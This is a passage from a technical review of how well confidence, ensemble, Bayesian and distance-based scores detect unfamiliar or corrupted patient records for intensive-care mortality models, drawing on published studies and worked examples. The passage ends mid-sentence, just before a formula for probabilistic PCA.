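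For a mortality model, detecting worse predictions seems more useful than detecting any change in the inputs, because worse predictions could harm patients. A detector that looks only at the inputs will also raise alarms about irrelevant changes. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* criticizes the standard methods for tables because they don't distinguish changes in variables that matter for the prediction from changes in variables that don't.

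The definition of scope is hard to apply to predicted risks, though. If a model predicts a 13% risk and the patient dies, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, so one can only judge accuracy over a group. Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count because labeled datasets exist, which is true of a benchmark. But a hospital facing a new disease has no outcomes for it at first, so it can see that the patients are different before it can know whether the predictions are worse.

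Unfamiliar patients often get worse predictions. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, reports this both when comparing the performance of intensive care units and when predicting falls. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose scoring each outside patient's similarity to the development data, grouping the patients by that score, and checking the model's performance in each group.

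One study of Dutch patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter compared a model's overall performance on outside patients with its performance in subgroups. In several settings, the model seemed to do poorly overall but did as well in some subgroups as it had in the original validation. In others, an acceptable overall result hid poor performance in particular subgroups. Bad predictions for very different patients are less of a concern if the model is used only on the population it was built for, especially if a detector flags them. They matter more if the model moves to a new hospital, because those patients are among the people it has to serve.

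## Rising confidence on corrupted values and other hospitals' records

A group of patients can overlap so much with the training data that no detector could pick it out, but a heart rate of 85,000 is clearly detectable. When researchers corrupt a column by multiplying its values, most of the altered rows end up far outside the training data. Larger factors should make these rows easier to detect, but they make them harder to detect with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network.

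### Multiplying one column by 10, 100 or 1,000

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the corruption test on mortality models trained on eICU and on MIMIC-IV. They repeated it for 100 randomly chosen columns and five training runs, and averaged the AUC-ROCs. The table shows the results for the maximum softmax probability with the plain network and the ResNet.

| Network | Trained on | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
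|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | eICU | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Plain | MIMIC-IV | 45.7% | 31.7% | 21.8% |
| ResNet | eICU | 49.4% | 35.1% | 16.8% |
| ResNet | MIMIC-IV | 52.2% | 38.0% | 23.1% |

At a factor of 1,000, the plain network's detector ranks a random corrupted eICU row as more anomalous than a random clean row only about one time in seven. Scores computed from the logits are no better. The energy score, for example, ranks the corrupted row as more anomalous 13.8% of the time.

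In the original version of this test, Ulmer and colleagues also found that the AUC-ROC fell with larger factors for most of their models, including logistic regression. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) repeated the test on five tables in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*. With a ResNet, the AUC-ROC on eICU fell from 47.9% to 30.6% and then to 13.2% as the factor increased. On a table about diabetic eye disease, it started lower, at 25.6%, and fell to 15.5% and then to 10.5%. For tables about dry beans and wine, they used factors of only 2, 3 and 4 because overconfidence already appeared at that scale.

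The factor by which a value is multiplied is a poor guide to the size of a real error. A factor of 1,000 therefore can't be dismissed as unrealistic just because it is large, and the results for a factor of 10, which are not far from chance, offer little reassurance. Suppose heart rate averages 85 with a standard deviation of 15, and a nurse types 850 instead of 85. The standardized value jumps from 0 to 51. If researchers multiply standardized values, a factor of 10 produces a 51 only for a patient who was already about five standard deviations above average, while a factor of 100 does so for someone about half a standard deviation above it. An extra zero in a record can therefore be closer to the test with a factor of 100 than to the one with a factor of 10.

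A range check would catch a heart rate of 850, so the results matter more as evidence about what the score measures. If confidence rises when a value becomes impossible, there is little reason to trust it to flag values that are unusual but plausible.

### How a straight line becomes certainty

Logistic regression shows the mechanism most simply. Suppose a model has one standardized column $x$ and computes the logit difference between death and survival as

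$$z = 0.8x - 1$$

A patient with $x = 2$ has $z = 0.6$. The predicted risk of death is 65%, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.65 and the patient looks borderline. Multiplying the column by 10 gives $x = 20$ and $z = 15$, and the maximum softmax probability rises above 0.999999. The model has no information about patients with $x = 20$, but it still applies the slope it learned from ordinary patients, however far this patient is from them.

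Not every patient behaves like this one. Here are four, with their maximum softmax probabilities before and after the corruption:

| Original $x$ | Clean | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.9991 |
| 2 | 0.65 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The patient with $x = 0$ never changes, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. The patient with $x = 0.1$ first looks more suspicious, because a factor of 10 moves this patient close to $z = 0$, and looks familiar only at a factor of 100. The patient with $x = -1$ ends up with a near-certain prediction of survival. This is probably the most dangerous of the four outcomes, because a doctor may well question a 99.99% risk of death but is unlikely to question a risk of 0.01%.

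Real models have hundreds of columns, so one column usually has a small weight and the effect appears only at larger factors. Suppose the logit differences of ordinary patients follow a bell curve with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the corrupted column is independent of the others and has a weight of only 0.05. The AUC-ROC is then 0.50 for a factor of 10, 0.28 for a factor of 100 and 0.03 for a factor of 1,000. The ResNet's results follow roughly this pattern but don't fall as low at the largest factor, possibly because some columns hardly affect the prediction. If 28% of the columns had no effect, and corrupting any of the others made every altered row more confident than every clean one, the average AUC-ROC across columns would be 0.14.

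Neural networks are more flexible than logistic regression, so one might hope that they would bend back toward uncertainty outside the training data. The most common kind can't keep bending forever. Its units apply the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A small example with two such units is

$$z = 0.5\max(0, x) + 0.3\max(0, x - 1) - 0.7$$

Below $x = 0$, both units are off and $z$ stays at −0.7. Between 0 and 1, one unit is on and $z$ rises with a slope of 0.5. Above 1, both are on, and the formula simplifies to $z = 0.8x - 1$, the same line as before. No units are left to switch, so $z$ stays on this line, and a patient with $x = 20$ gets the same extreme confidence as in logistic regression.

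The network that Ulmer and colleagues used for MIMIC-III had one hidden layer of 30 units. If one column increases while the other 587 stay fixed, the input to each unit changes linearly, so each unit switches on or off at most once. The logit difference therefore has at most 30 bends and is a straight line after the last one. Deeper networks can have many more bends, but the number is still finite.

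With many columns, each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of the input space, and the network is affine (linear plus a constant) within each region. The training data occupy a limited part of this space, but the outermost regions extend to infinity, so the slopes that fit the farthest training patients in a region also apply to all points beyond them in that region.

### What the two theorems prove

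Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this argument into a theorem. They multiply a whole input $x$ by a number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. For almost every $x$, there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ approaches certainty:

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

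The proof has three steps:

1. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the growing input must eventually stay in one of them.
2. Within that region, each logit is a constant plus $\alpha$ times a slope. The class with the largest slope eventually leads, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
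3. The softmax function converts an unlimited lead into a probability of 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in any region. If they did, their logits would rise together and the gap between them would not grow. Hein and colleagues call it "hardly imaginable" that this would happen in a normally trained network unless its output were constant. The two-unit example has such a region below $x = 0$, where both units are off. With dozens of units and hundreds of columns, a region like that seems much less likely to matter.

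The corruption test multiplies a single feature rather than the whole row. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version of the result for this case, in which one feature grows and the others stay fixed. If every coefficient in the final region is nonzero, the predicted probabilities stop responding to small changes in the input and settle at fixed values. If the coefficients of the growing feature also differ between all the classes, one class ends up with a probability of 1. They extend the first conclusion to ensembles and other methods that combine several networks.

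With two classes, confidence eventually rises only if the growing feature still affects the logit difference in the final region. If the feature's coefficient is the same for both classes (zero, for example), the difference stays constant and so does the confidence. This happens when the decision boundary (the line where the two classes are equally likely) runs parallel to the feature's axis. An input near such a boundary stays uncertain however large the feature gets. If the boundary is tilted even slightly, the input eventually moves away from it and confidence rises. In one two-dimensional example, Ulmer and Cinà found a zero coefficient at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in a single outer region.

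The theorem also doesn't cover categorical features, because a value such as "surgical admission" can't be multiplied by a thousand. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to networks with GELU units, which use a smooth activation function that behaves like ReLU for very large inputs.

Recalibration doesn't solve the problem. Hein and colleagues point out that dividing the logits by a temperature can't remove it, because the largest logit's growing lead over the others still grows after division by a constant. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found in the 2024 study that calibration improved detection only marginally.

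### From the limit to a moderate shift

A limit theorem doesn't specify how far out an input has to be before the confidence becomes a problem, because that depends on each network's slopes. Hein and colleagues measured this for images by scaling up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

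Most of these inputs have pixel values too large for a valid image, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the dataset. Restricting inputs to a bounded range therefore doesn't reliably prevent high confidence, at least on inputs constructed to be confidently misclassified.

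The theorem is also a poor guide to which network will fail first. In the 2024 study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested two kinds of ReLU network on CIFAR-10 inputs scaled by a factor of 10. The AUC-ROC was 14.3% for a plain network and 88.0% for a ResNet-32, a deeper network designed for images. The theorem applies to both, so both should eventually become overconfident as the scaling increases, but the ResNet-32 still detected these inputs well. Networks for tabular data also have to be tested to find out how they behave on scaled inputs.

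Training can increase how far an input must be scaled before a network becomes highly confident. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give nearly uniform probabilities on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On digits it rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, far beyond any error in a hospital record. The method also requires deciding what the noise should look like, which is harder for a table of correlated measurements than for a grid of pixels.

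### Models that stop extrapolating

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of thresholds, such as whether the highest heart rate is above 120, and predicts the share of deaths among the training patients in the same branch. Suppose 30 of the 100 training patients in the branch above 120 died, and the tree doesn't split that branch again. Then a heart rate of 130, 850 or 85,000 gives a 30% risk and a maximum softmax probability of 0.70. In a corruption test, the AUC-ROC should therefore level off once the altered values have passed the last threshold for that column, rather than keep falling as it does for ReLU networks.

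This matters because tree models are popular for tables. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), which tests uncertainty measures on 23 tables, uses gradient-boosted trees on the grounds that they are state of the art for this kind of data. A boosted model's predictions also level off, because the model adds up the outputs of many trees and a sum of constants is constant.

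A tree's confidence can still be high where it levels off. If only 2% of the patients in the outermost branch died, the corrupted row gets a maximum softmax probability of 0.98 and triggers no warning. In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) trained random forests (averages of many trees) and ReLU networks on artificial data inside a square, then mapped their predictions over a square twice as wide. Both were overconfident in the outer area. The forest's confidence there stays at the level it had at the edge of the training data, while the network's can keep rising.

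Other models become less certain with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves that confidence also falls with distance for a classifier combined with a second network that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. So overconfidence at a distance depends on the model and isn't inherent to classification.

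Researchers disagree about what a model should predict for a row it has no information about. Hein and colleagues want equal probabilities, which for a mortality model would be 50% for death and 50% for survival. Dey and colleagues want the model to predict each class at its frequency in the training data. Their answer seems better as a prediction, since a patient with an unreadable record is more likely to survive than to die. But at the MIMIC-III death rate of 13.23%, it gives every such patient a maximum softmax probability of 0.87. The detector would then rank a corrupted row as more familiar than any ordinary patient with a predicted risk of death between 14% and 86%.

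### Swapping the hospitals

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested models trained on each collection against patients from the other, using only the variables found in both. The table shows the AUC-ROC of the maximum softmax probability for each direction, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Network | Trained on eICU, tested against MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested against eICU |
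|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.2% ± 1.2 | 13.4% ± 7.7 |
| ResNet | 63.6% ± 5.0 | 19.5% ± 10.3 |
| FT-Transformer | 74.3% ± 2.5 | 66.1% ± 7.6 |

The plain network's detector doesn't help in either direction. To catch 95% of the eICU patients with the MIMIC-IV model, a hospital would have to flag 99.1% of its ordinary patients as well, which is worse than the 95% that random flagging would require. To catch 95% of the MIMIC-IV patients with the eICU model, it would have to flag 94.7%, about the same as random flagging.

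Both studies led by Azizmalayeri attribute the difference between the two directions to the diversity of the training data. A model trained on eICU's many hospitals has learned from more kinds of patients and recording practices than one trained on MIMIC-IV's single hospital, so new records may differ less from its training data. The 2024 study compares this to image classifiers, where models trained on CIFAR-100 were less overconfident on other datasets than models trained on CIFAR-10.

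This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which could lower confidence regardless of how varied the pictures are. Diversity also did not help when the researchers multiplied columns, since the plain network did worse at every factor when trained on eICU than on MIMIC-IV. A cleaner test would be to train one model on a single large eICU hospital and another on the same number of patients from many eICU hospitals, then give both the same OOD data.

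Differences in risk probably account for part of the gap. In these cohorts, MIMIC-IV patients died nearly twice as often as eICU patients. A model trained on MIMIC-IV that estimated everyone's risk correctly would therefore give most eICU patients a lower risk, and so a higher maximum softmax probability, than MIMIC-IV patients. If the logit differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, this alone would give an AUC-ROC of about 30%, or about 70% with the datasets swapped. The observed gap is in the same direction, but differences in risk can't explain a value as low as 13.4%.

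Extrapolation could explain the rest, and its effect may be stronger in one direction than the other. As an invented example, suppose one collection records heart rate every hour and the other every five minutes, giving 48 and 576 readings over 48 hours. If the number of readings has a standard deviation of 15 in the hourly data, a typical patient from the five-minute collection is 35 standard deviations above the hourly average, and a ReLU network trained on the hourly data will extrapolate a long way. For a model trained on the five-minute data, the new patients would have fewer readings than average, but a count can't fall below zero. If the standard deviation there were 150, they would be only about 3.5 standard deviations below average. An ordinary difference in record-keeping could therefore act like the corruption test in one direction only, even if neither hospital's patients were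 more varied than the other's.

The large standard deviations in the right-hand column would fit this account. Training data determine a network's slopes less tightly beyond the range of the training patients than within it, so two networks that predict equally well on ordinary patients can extrapolate quite differently. The ResNet's largest logit, used as a detector in the same test, averaged 38.0% with a standard deviation of 26.5 points. A hospital that trained such a model once would have little idea where in this spread its own model fell.

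Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty also did poorly in the earlier swap between MIMIC-III and eICU. Ulmer and colleagues report that two simple models of the input data did best in both directions. Yet classifiers trained on either collection predicted deaths well in the other, so a perfect detector would mostly have flagged good predictions, as with the elective admissions.

### The transformer does better, for reasons that are not settled

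The FT-Transformer is the only one of the three networks whose maximum softmax probability was above chance in both directions of the swap. It also behaved more sensibly when the researchers multiplied columns:

| Trained on | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | 48.4% | 49.6% | 62.9% |

These numbers rise with the size of the error, as expected, but they are still low. On MIMIC-IV, the detector is at chance for errors of a factor of 100. Even at a factor of 1,000, a random corrupted row scores as more familiar than a random clean row more than a third of the time.

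In the swap, the eICU model's score of 74.3% is about what one would expect if the transformer predicted higher risks for the sicker MIMIC-IV patients, regardless of where they came from. The 66.1% in the other direction is more convincing, because there the difference in risk should pull the AUC-ROC below 50%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues first suggested that attention helps because it lets the network use relationships between columns. In principle, this could expose combinations of values that no real patient has, such as an average heart rate above the maximum. Their later, more modest explanation is that the proofs of overconfidence assume a network that is linear within regions, and attention breaks that assumption. A network with attention can still be overconfident for reasons the proofs don't cover.

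Layer normalization may be part of the answer. Many transformers use this step to rescale their internal activations to a standard size. If it comes just before the final layer, no input can make the logits grow without limit, and the confidence has a ceiling below 1. That would fit another theorem in the 2024 study, under which a network with a linear last layer can approach certainty on a growing input only if at least one activation just before that layer goes to infinity. The study's correction, based on this theorem, adds unusually large activations to the novelty score, and it made little difference to the transformer.

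Training can also limit the logits. LogitNorm, which holds the overall size of the logits constant during training, raised the plain network's results on corrupted eICU data to 55.0%, 61.7% and 64.6%. On the diabetic eye disease table, it gave 35.2%, 32.6% and 31.7%, so it did not solve the problem there.

The transformer does not reliably become less confident far from the training data either. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a plain network, a ResNet and a transformer on a toy problem with two input variables and several classes, then plotted the entropy of the predictions over a wide area. The plain network and the ResNet became more confident with distance from the training data, while the transformer became more confident in some directions and less confident in others. On the diabetic eye table, the transformer's AUC-ROC was 38.4% when values were scaled by a factor of 10 and 47.3%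 for a factor of 100. It rose above chance only for a factor of 1,000, reaching 61.8%.

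## Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks on the same records

Two networks can predict deaths equally well among ordinary patients and still give very different risks to an unfamiliar one. Several methods therefore produce many predictions for each patient and treat disagreement as a warning. The predictions should be close together if the training data contain plenty of similar patients and spread out if they contain none. That spread would reveal the epistemic uncertainty that a single risk score leaves out.

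This sounds more promising than a threshold on one network's confidence, but on intensive-care records it hasn't worked much better.

### Where the extra predictions come from

The most direct method is to train several models, called an ensemble, and run each patient through all of them. Meijerink and colleagues trained five networks on the same patients, with different random starting weights and the patients shuffled differently. They also fitted five logistic regressions to bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is drawn from the patients at random with replacement, so it repeats some and omits about 37%.

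An anchored ensemble is designed to keep its networks different from one another. Each network gets its own random set of weights, called an anchor, and training penalizes the distance between the network's weights and that anchor. Where the data do little to determine a weight, the networks should stay near their separate anchors and so disagree.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step. Developers normally disable it before making predictions, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same patient's record through the network repeatedly. Meijerink and colleagues used 100 runs per patient.

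Bayes-by-Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it draws a random value for each weight and runs the network, then repeats with new draws. Training balances the fit to the data against a penalty for learning distributions that differ from a prior, a distribution over the weights that the developers choose in advance.

### Measuring the disagreement

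Suppose these methods give a patient the death risks $p_1, \dots, p_K$, with average $\bar{p}$. The simplest measure of disagreement is their standard deviation. Another common score is predictive entropy, $H(\bar{p})$, which is the entropy of the average prediction. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 bits when either outcome is certain to 1 bit when death and survival are equally likely. (Ulmer and colleagues and Ulmer and Cinà both describe this the wrong way round in their prose.) Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

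$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{H(p_1) + \dots + H(p_K)}{K}$$

Here are four invented patients, each with predictions from three networks:

| Patient | Predicted risks | Average | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.00 bit | 0.19 bits |
| C | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.00 bit | 0.11 bits |
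| D | 0.007, 0.018, 0.047 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 bits | 0.01 bits |

Patients A and B have the same average risk and the same predictive entropy, 1 bit. Every network gives A an even chance, but the networks give B different risks. The separate predictions for B have entropies of 0.72, 1 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.81. Subtracting this average from the predictive entropy gives a mutual information of 0.19 bits. For A, every prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

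With two classes, predictive entropy ranks patients exactly as the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction does, so an ensemble scored this way still flags patients whose predicted risk is near 50%. Researchers still use this score for clinical models. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes a Bayesian network that predicts deaths in MIMIC-IV, and uses predictive entropy to decide which predictions to leave to a doctor. This is reasonable for finding patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, but it can't separate patient A from patient B.

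The problem also affects the other two measures. The networks' logits are equally spread out for C (−1, 0 and 1) and D (−5, −4 and −3), but D's mutual information is about 12 times smaller because the sigmoid function squeezes low risks together. An unfamiliar patient with a low predicted risk can therefore look familiar even when the networks' logits differ. The standard deviation of the logits would be the same for C and D.

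### A hopeful result from online advertising

Much of the early optimism about ensembles came from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared these methods on images, text and one table. The table had 37 million rows about online advertisements, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical columns, and the task was to predict clicks. To simulate changes in the data, the researchers replaced each category with a random new one, with a probability that they raised in steps.

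Ensembles of ten networks did best at most levels of change, and their lead generally grew as the data got worse. Dropout overtook them on one measure of the predicted probabilities once the replacement rate passed 60%. The researchers left stochastic variational inference, the family of methods that includes Bayes-by-Backprop, out of the plots because it performed too poorly. They concluded that ensembles seemed to do best on most measures across all their data, and that five networks might be enough.

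Meijerink and colleagues objected that the test used a single table with an artificial change, whereas new patients are likely to have new combinations of features. The test showed that an ensemble's click predictions stayed better than those of other methods, but it did not show that the ensemble's uncertainty could pick out the altered rows. The alterations also never pushed a value far outside the training data, because the software assigned every new category to one of a fixed number of existing buckets. A heart rate of 85,000 is not assigned to a bucket in this way, so it can lie far outside the training data.

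### The clinical tests of 2020

Ensembles did help with one task on MIMIC-III, which was choosing patients to set aside because their predictions were too uncertain. When Meijerink and colleagues used class weighting and set aside the most uncertain patients, the AUC-ROC for predicting death among the rest rose more with ensembles than with single models. The advantage was small when they set aside only 20% of patients, which they considered about the most a hospital would accept.

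In this study, averaged predictions detected most of the withheld patient groups at near-chance levels. The ensembles also became more certain on average when the researchers multiplied the values in a column. Using more flexible models or a smaller training set did not remove the regions of high confidence far from the data. All of these scores used the entropy of the average prediction, so the poor detection might be due to the score rather than the ensembles.

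Ulmer and colleagues answered that objection by also testing standard deviation and mutual information. With these measures, the MIMIC-III newborns were still the only withheld group detected. In the corruption test, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop were the only classifiers whose AUC-ROCs did not fall.

The same two methods also stood out when the researchers trained on MIMIC-III and used eICU as the OOD data, and the bootstrapped ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout improved slightly. None of this held when they trained on eICU and used MIMIC-III as the OOD data. Ulmer and colleagues therefore attribute the good scores to peculiarities of the training data and of the weights the models learned. A hospital could not have known in advance which direction its own case resembled.

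Bayes-by-Backprop also had a more basic problem, which was that it could hardly predict deaths. The table shows the AUC-ROC for that task on ordinary test patients:

| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.847 | 0.842 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.832 |
| Bayes-by-Backprop | 0.628 | 0.611 |

The researchers tried 60 configurations of Bayes-by-Backprop on each dataset, compared with 40 for the single network. They suspect that its success on corrupted values came from underfitting. This is plausible, because networks with nearly random weights would have different slopes, so their predictions would also diverge as the values in one column grew. Such a detector would flag large values even if the networks fit the patient data poorly.

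The anchored ensemble is a more serious candidate, as it scored only 0.01 to 0.015 lower on the prediction task. Ulmer and colleagues think the anchors made its networks more diverse. The ensemble also predicted deaths better than any other model in the collection it hadn't trained on, with AUC-ROCs of 0.88 on eICU and 0.91 on MIMIC-III. Oddly, every model in the study scored higher on the other collection than on test patients from the collection it trained on.

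### What the theorem says about averaged predictions

Ulmer and Cinà offer one explanation for these failures in ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes-by-Backprop. All three methods combine predictions from several ReLU networks into a final score. As in the single-network theorem, one feature grows without limit while the others stay fixed, and every coefficient must be nonzero in the region where each network ends up. Under these conditions, the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the predictions, predictive entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values.

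The proof builds on the single-network result that the gradient of each network's probabilities with respect to the input shrinks to zero, so small changes in the input stop affecting them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and its length can't exceed the average of their lengths, so the gradient of the averaged prediction also shrinks to zero. The other scores are functions of the predicted probabilities, and similar steps show that their gradients shrink to zero too.

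A fixed value isn't necessarily a confident one, though. If the growing feature also has different coefficients for death and survival, each network's probability for one outcome approaches 1, but that outcome can differ between networks. With five networks, the mutual information is 0 bits if they all predict the same outcome, which is lower than for any ordinary patient on whom their predictions differ even slightly. If one network disagrees with the other four, it is 0.72 bits, which is probably higher than for almost every ordinary patient. The detection AUC-ROC is then roughly the share of corrupted rows on which the networks disagree.

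That share depends heavily on how similar the networks are. Suppose each network independently has the same chance of ending up certain that the patient will die:

| Chance per network | Rows on which all five agree | Approximate AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The networks' predictions can therefore still disagree at any distance from the data, but only if the networks have learned slopes in different directions. For a column with a clear effect on mortality, they will probably have learned the same direction. An ensemble might then be worst at detecting corrupted values in the columns that matter most for the prediction.

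Ulmer and Cinà plotted uncertainty for a toy problem with two input variables and saw that diversity among the networks was important. An ordinary ensemble left large areas of constant uncertainty beyond the data, while an anchored ensemble left much smaller ones. For Monte Carlo dropout, they cite earlier work suggesting that methods of its kind tend to explore variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks often find several. They accept that detection could work in theory when the networks are diverse enough, but note that it is often unreliable in practice.

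The theorem also doesn't cover the spread of the logits across networks. For example, two networks with one standardized column $x$ could have logit differences of $0.8x - 1$ and $0.6x - 1$. At $x = 2$, these are 0.6 and 0.2. At $x = 20$, they are 15 and 11, so both networks predict death with near certainty and the mutual information is almost zero. But the gap between the logit differences has grown from 0.4 to 4, and it keeps growing with $x$. The 2020 tests did not include this spread as a score. It seems worth trying on corrupted values, though it wouldn't help with patient groups that overlap with the training data.

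### Newer Bayesian networks and the newborns again

Later researchers have also had reservations about the standard methods. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, a paper on clinical decision support, describes dropout, Bayesian networks and ensembles as better than single networks but often unreliable and prone to underestimating epistemic uncertainty. Recent work has mostly tried to build better versions of these methods.

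Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, changed how a Bayesian network represents its weights. Bayes-by-Backprop normally treats every weight as independent. Toure and Stephens write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices,

$$W = AB^\top$$

and learn distributions for $A$ and $B$ instead. A layer that connects 128 units to 128 others has 16,384 weights, but with 15 columns in each thin matrix it needs only 3,840 entries. Weights that share entries then vary together, which the researchers argue spreads uncertainty through the network more coherently.

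The models were trained on 40,406 adult records from MIMIC-III, with 44 columns each, and 5,357 newborns served as OOD data. The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting deaths among adults and for detecting newborns by mutual information. SWAG fits a distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

| Model | Predicting deaths | Detecting newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.929 | 0.738 ± 0.061 |
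| Bayes-by-Backprop | 0.895 | 0.770 ± 0.051 |
| Thin matrices, random start | 0.895 | 0.802 ± 0.018 |
| Thin matrices, started from a trained network | 0.898 | 0.713 ± 0.069 |
| SWAG | 0.922 | 0.634 |

Bayes-by-Backprop scored 0.895, so it can predict deaths in MIMIC-III after all. Ulmer and colleagues had suspected that 588 columns were too many for their simple prior, and the result with 44 columns is consistent with that. Toure and Stephens also phased in the penalty for departing from the prior, which they say made training more stable. The two studies used different cohorts, so the exact difference between their scores means little.

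The detection results give only limited support for the new method. Newborns are an easy test, because they were the one group that even single networks had detected in 2020. The new method's lead over Bayes-by-Backprop is also small compared with the variation between runs, and with a different starting point it did worse than Bayes-by-Backprop. The paper lists 0.500 for a single network because it makes only one prediction per record, so its mutual information is always zero. That figure doesn't measure how well the maximum softmax probability would have done, so the benefit of the extra predictions is unclear.

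### Epistemic networks and SNGP

Training and storing many networks takes a lot of computation and memory. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proposes adding a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one. The epinet receives some of the main network's internal activations together with a random vector, and each new vector gives a different prediction for the same patient. Part of the epinet is a random function that training never changes. This part makes the predictions vary from the start, much as the anchors do in an anchored ensemble, and the trainable part can learn to cancel that variation where there are data.

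In clinical papers, ENN may stand for epistemic neural network or ensemble neural network. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the second meaning and compares an ensemble with SNGP on the MIMIC-III mortality task. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch or compress the distances between inputs. Its last layer then approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. So SNGP's uncertainty estimate doesn't depend on disagreement between several networks.

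Both models were transformers that took the 48 hours of measurements as a sequence instead of a row of summary statistics. The researchers combined eight networks for the ensemble and four for SNGP. The two predicted deaths about equally well, with AUC-ROCs of 0.858 and 0.855. To create OOD patients, the researchers altered varying shares of each patient's record by inserting random numbers or swapping in real entries from other patients. They set the threshold to flag 30% of ordinary test patients.

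| Altered records missed | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.62% | 0.615% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

A random score would have missed 70% at this threshold, so both methods did better than chance, and SNGP was clearly the better of the two. The ensemble even missed some patients whose records were at least half random numbers. The swapped entries are a more interesting test, because each entry is plausible by itself and only the combination is strange. But many of the resulting patients may be medically impossible, and Lindenmeyer and colleagues say it is unknown how relevant these tests are to real patient populations.

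SNGP might do better with a different architecture. Standard attention layers don't preserve distances, and neither does averaging a patient's entries into one summary, so the transformer loses some of the information SNGP relies on. On two toy problems where every layer did preserve distances, SNGP detected all the OOD points.

The threshold also allows a false-alarm rate of 30%. If 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients resembled the swapped records, SNGP would catch about 78 of them and raise 2,970 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. For the ensemble, it would be about one in 46.

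## Detectors based on distance, density or internal activations

A mortality model's maximum softmax probability can be close to 1 for a row that lies far from all its training data. Other detectors measure the row's distance from that data, or estimate how common such a row is, without using the model's confidence. Some of them use only the table's columns, while others use the mortality model's activations, usually those in the last layer before the logits.

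### What each detector computes

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. Developers train it on ID rows, so it becomes good at rebuilding the patterns common in them. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original row and the rebuilt one.

Probabilistic PCA (PPCA) assumes that every row is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus random noise. The rows then follow a many-dimensional bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$. The novelty score of a row $x$ is its negative log-likelihood:

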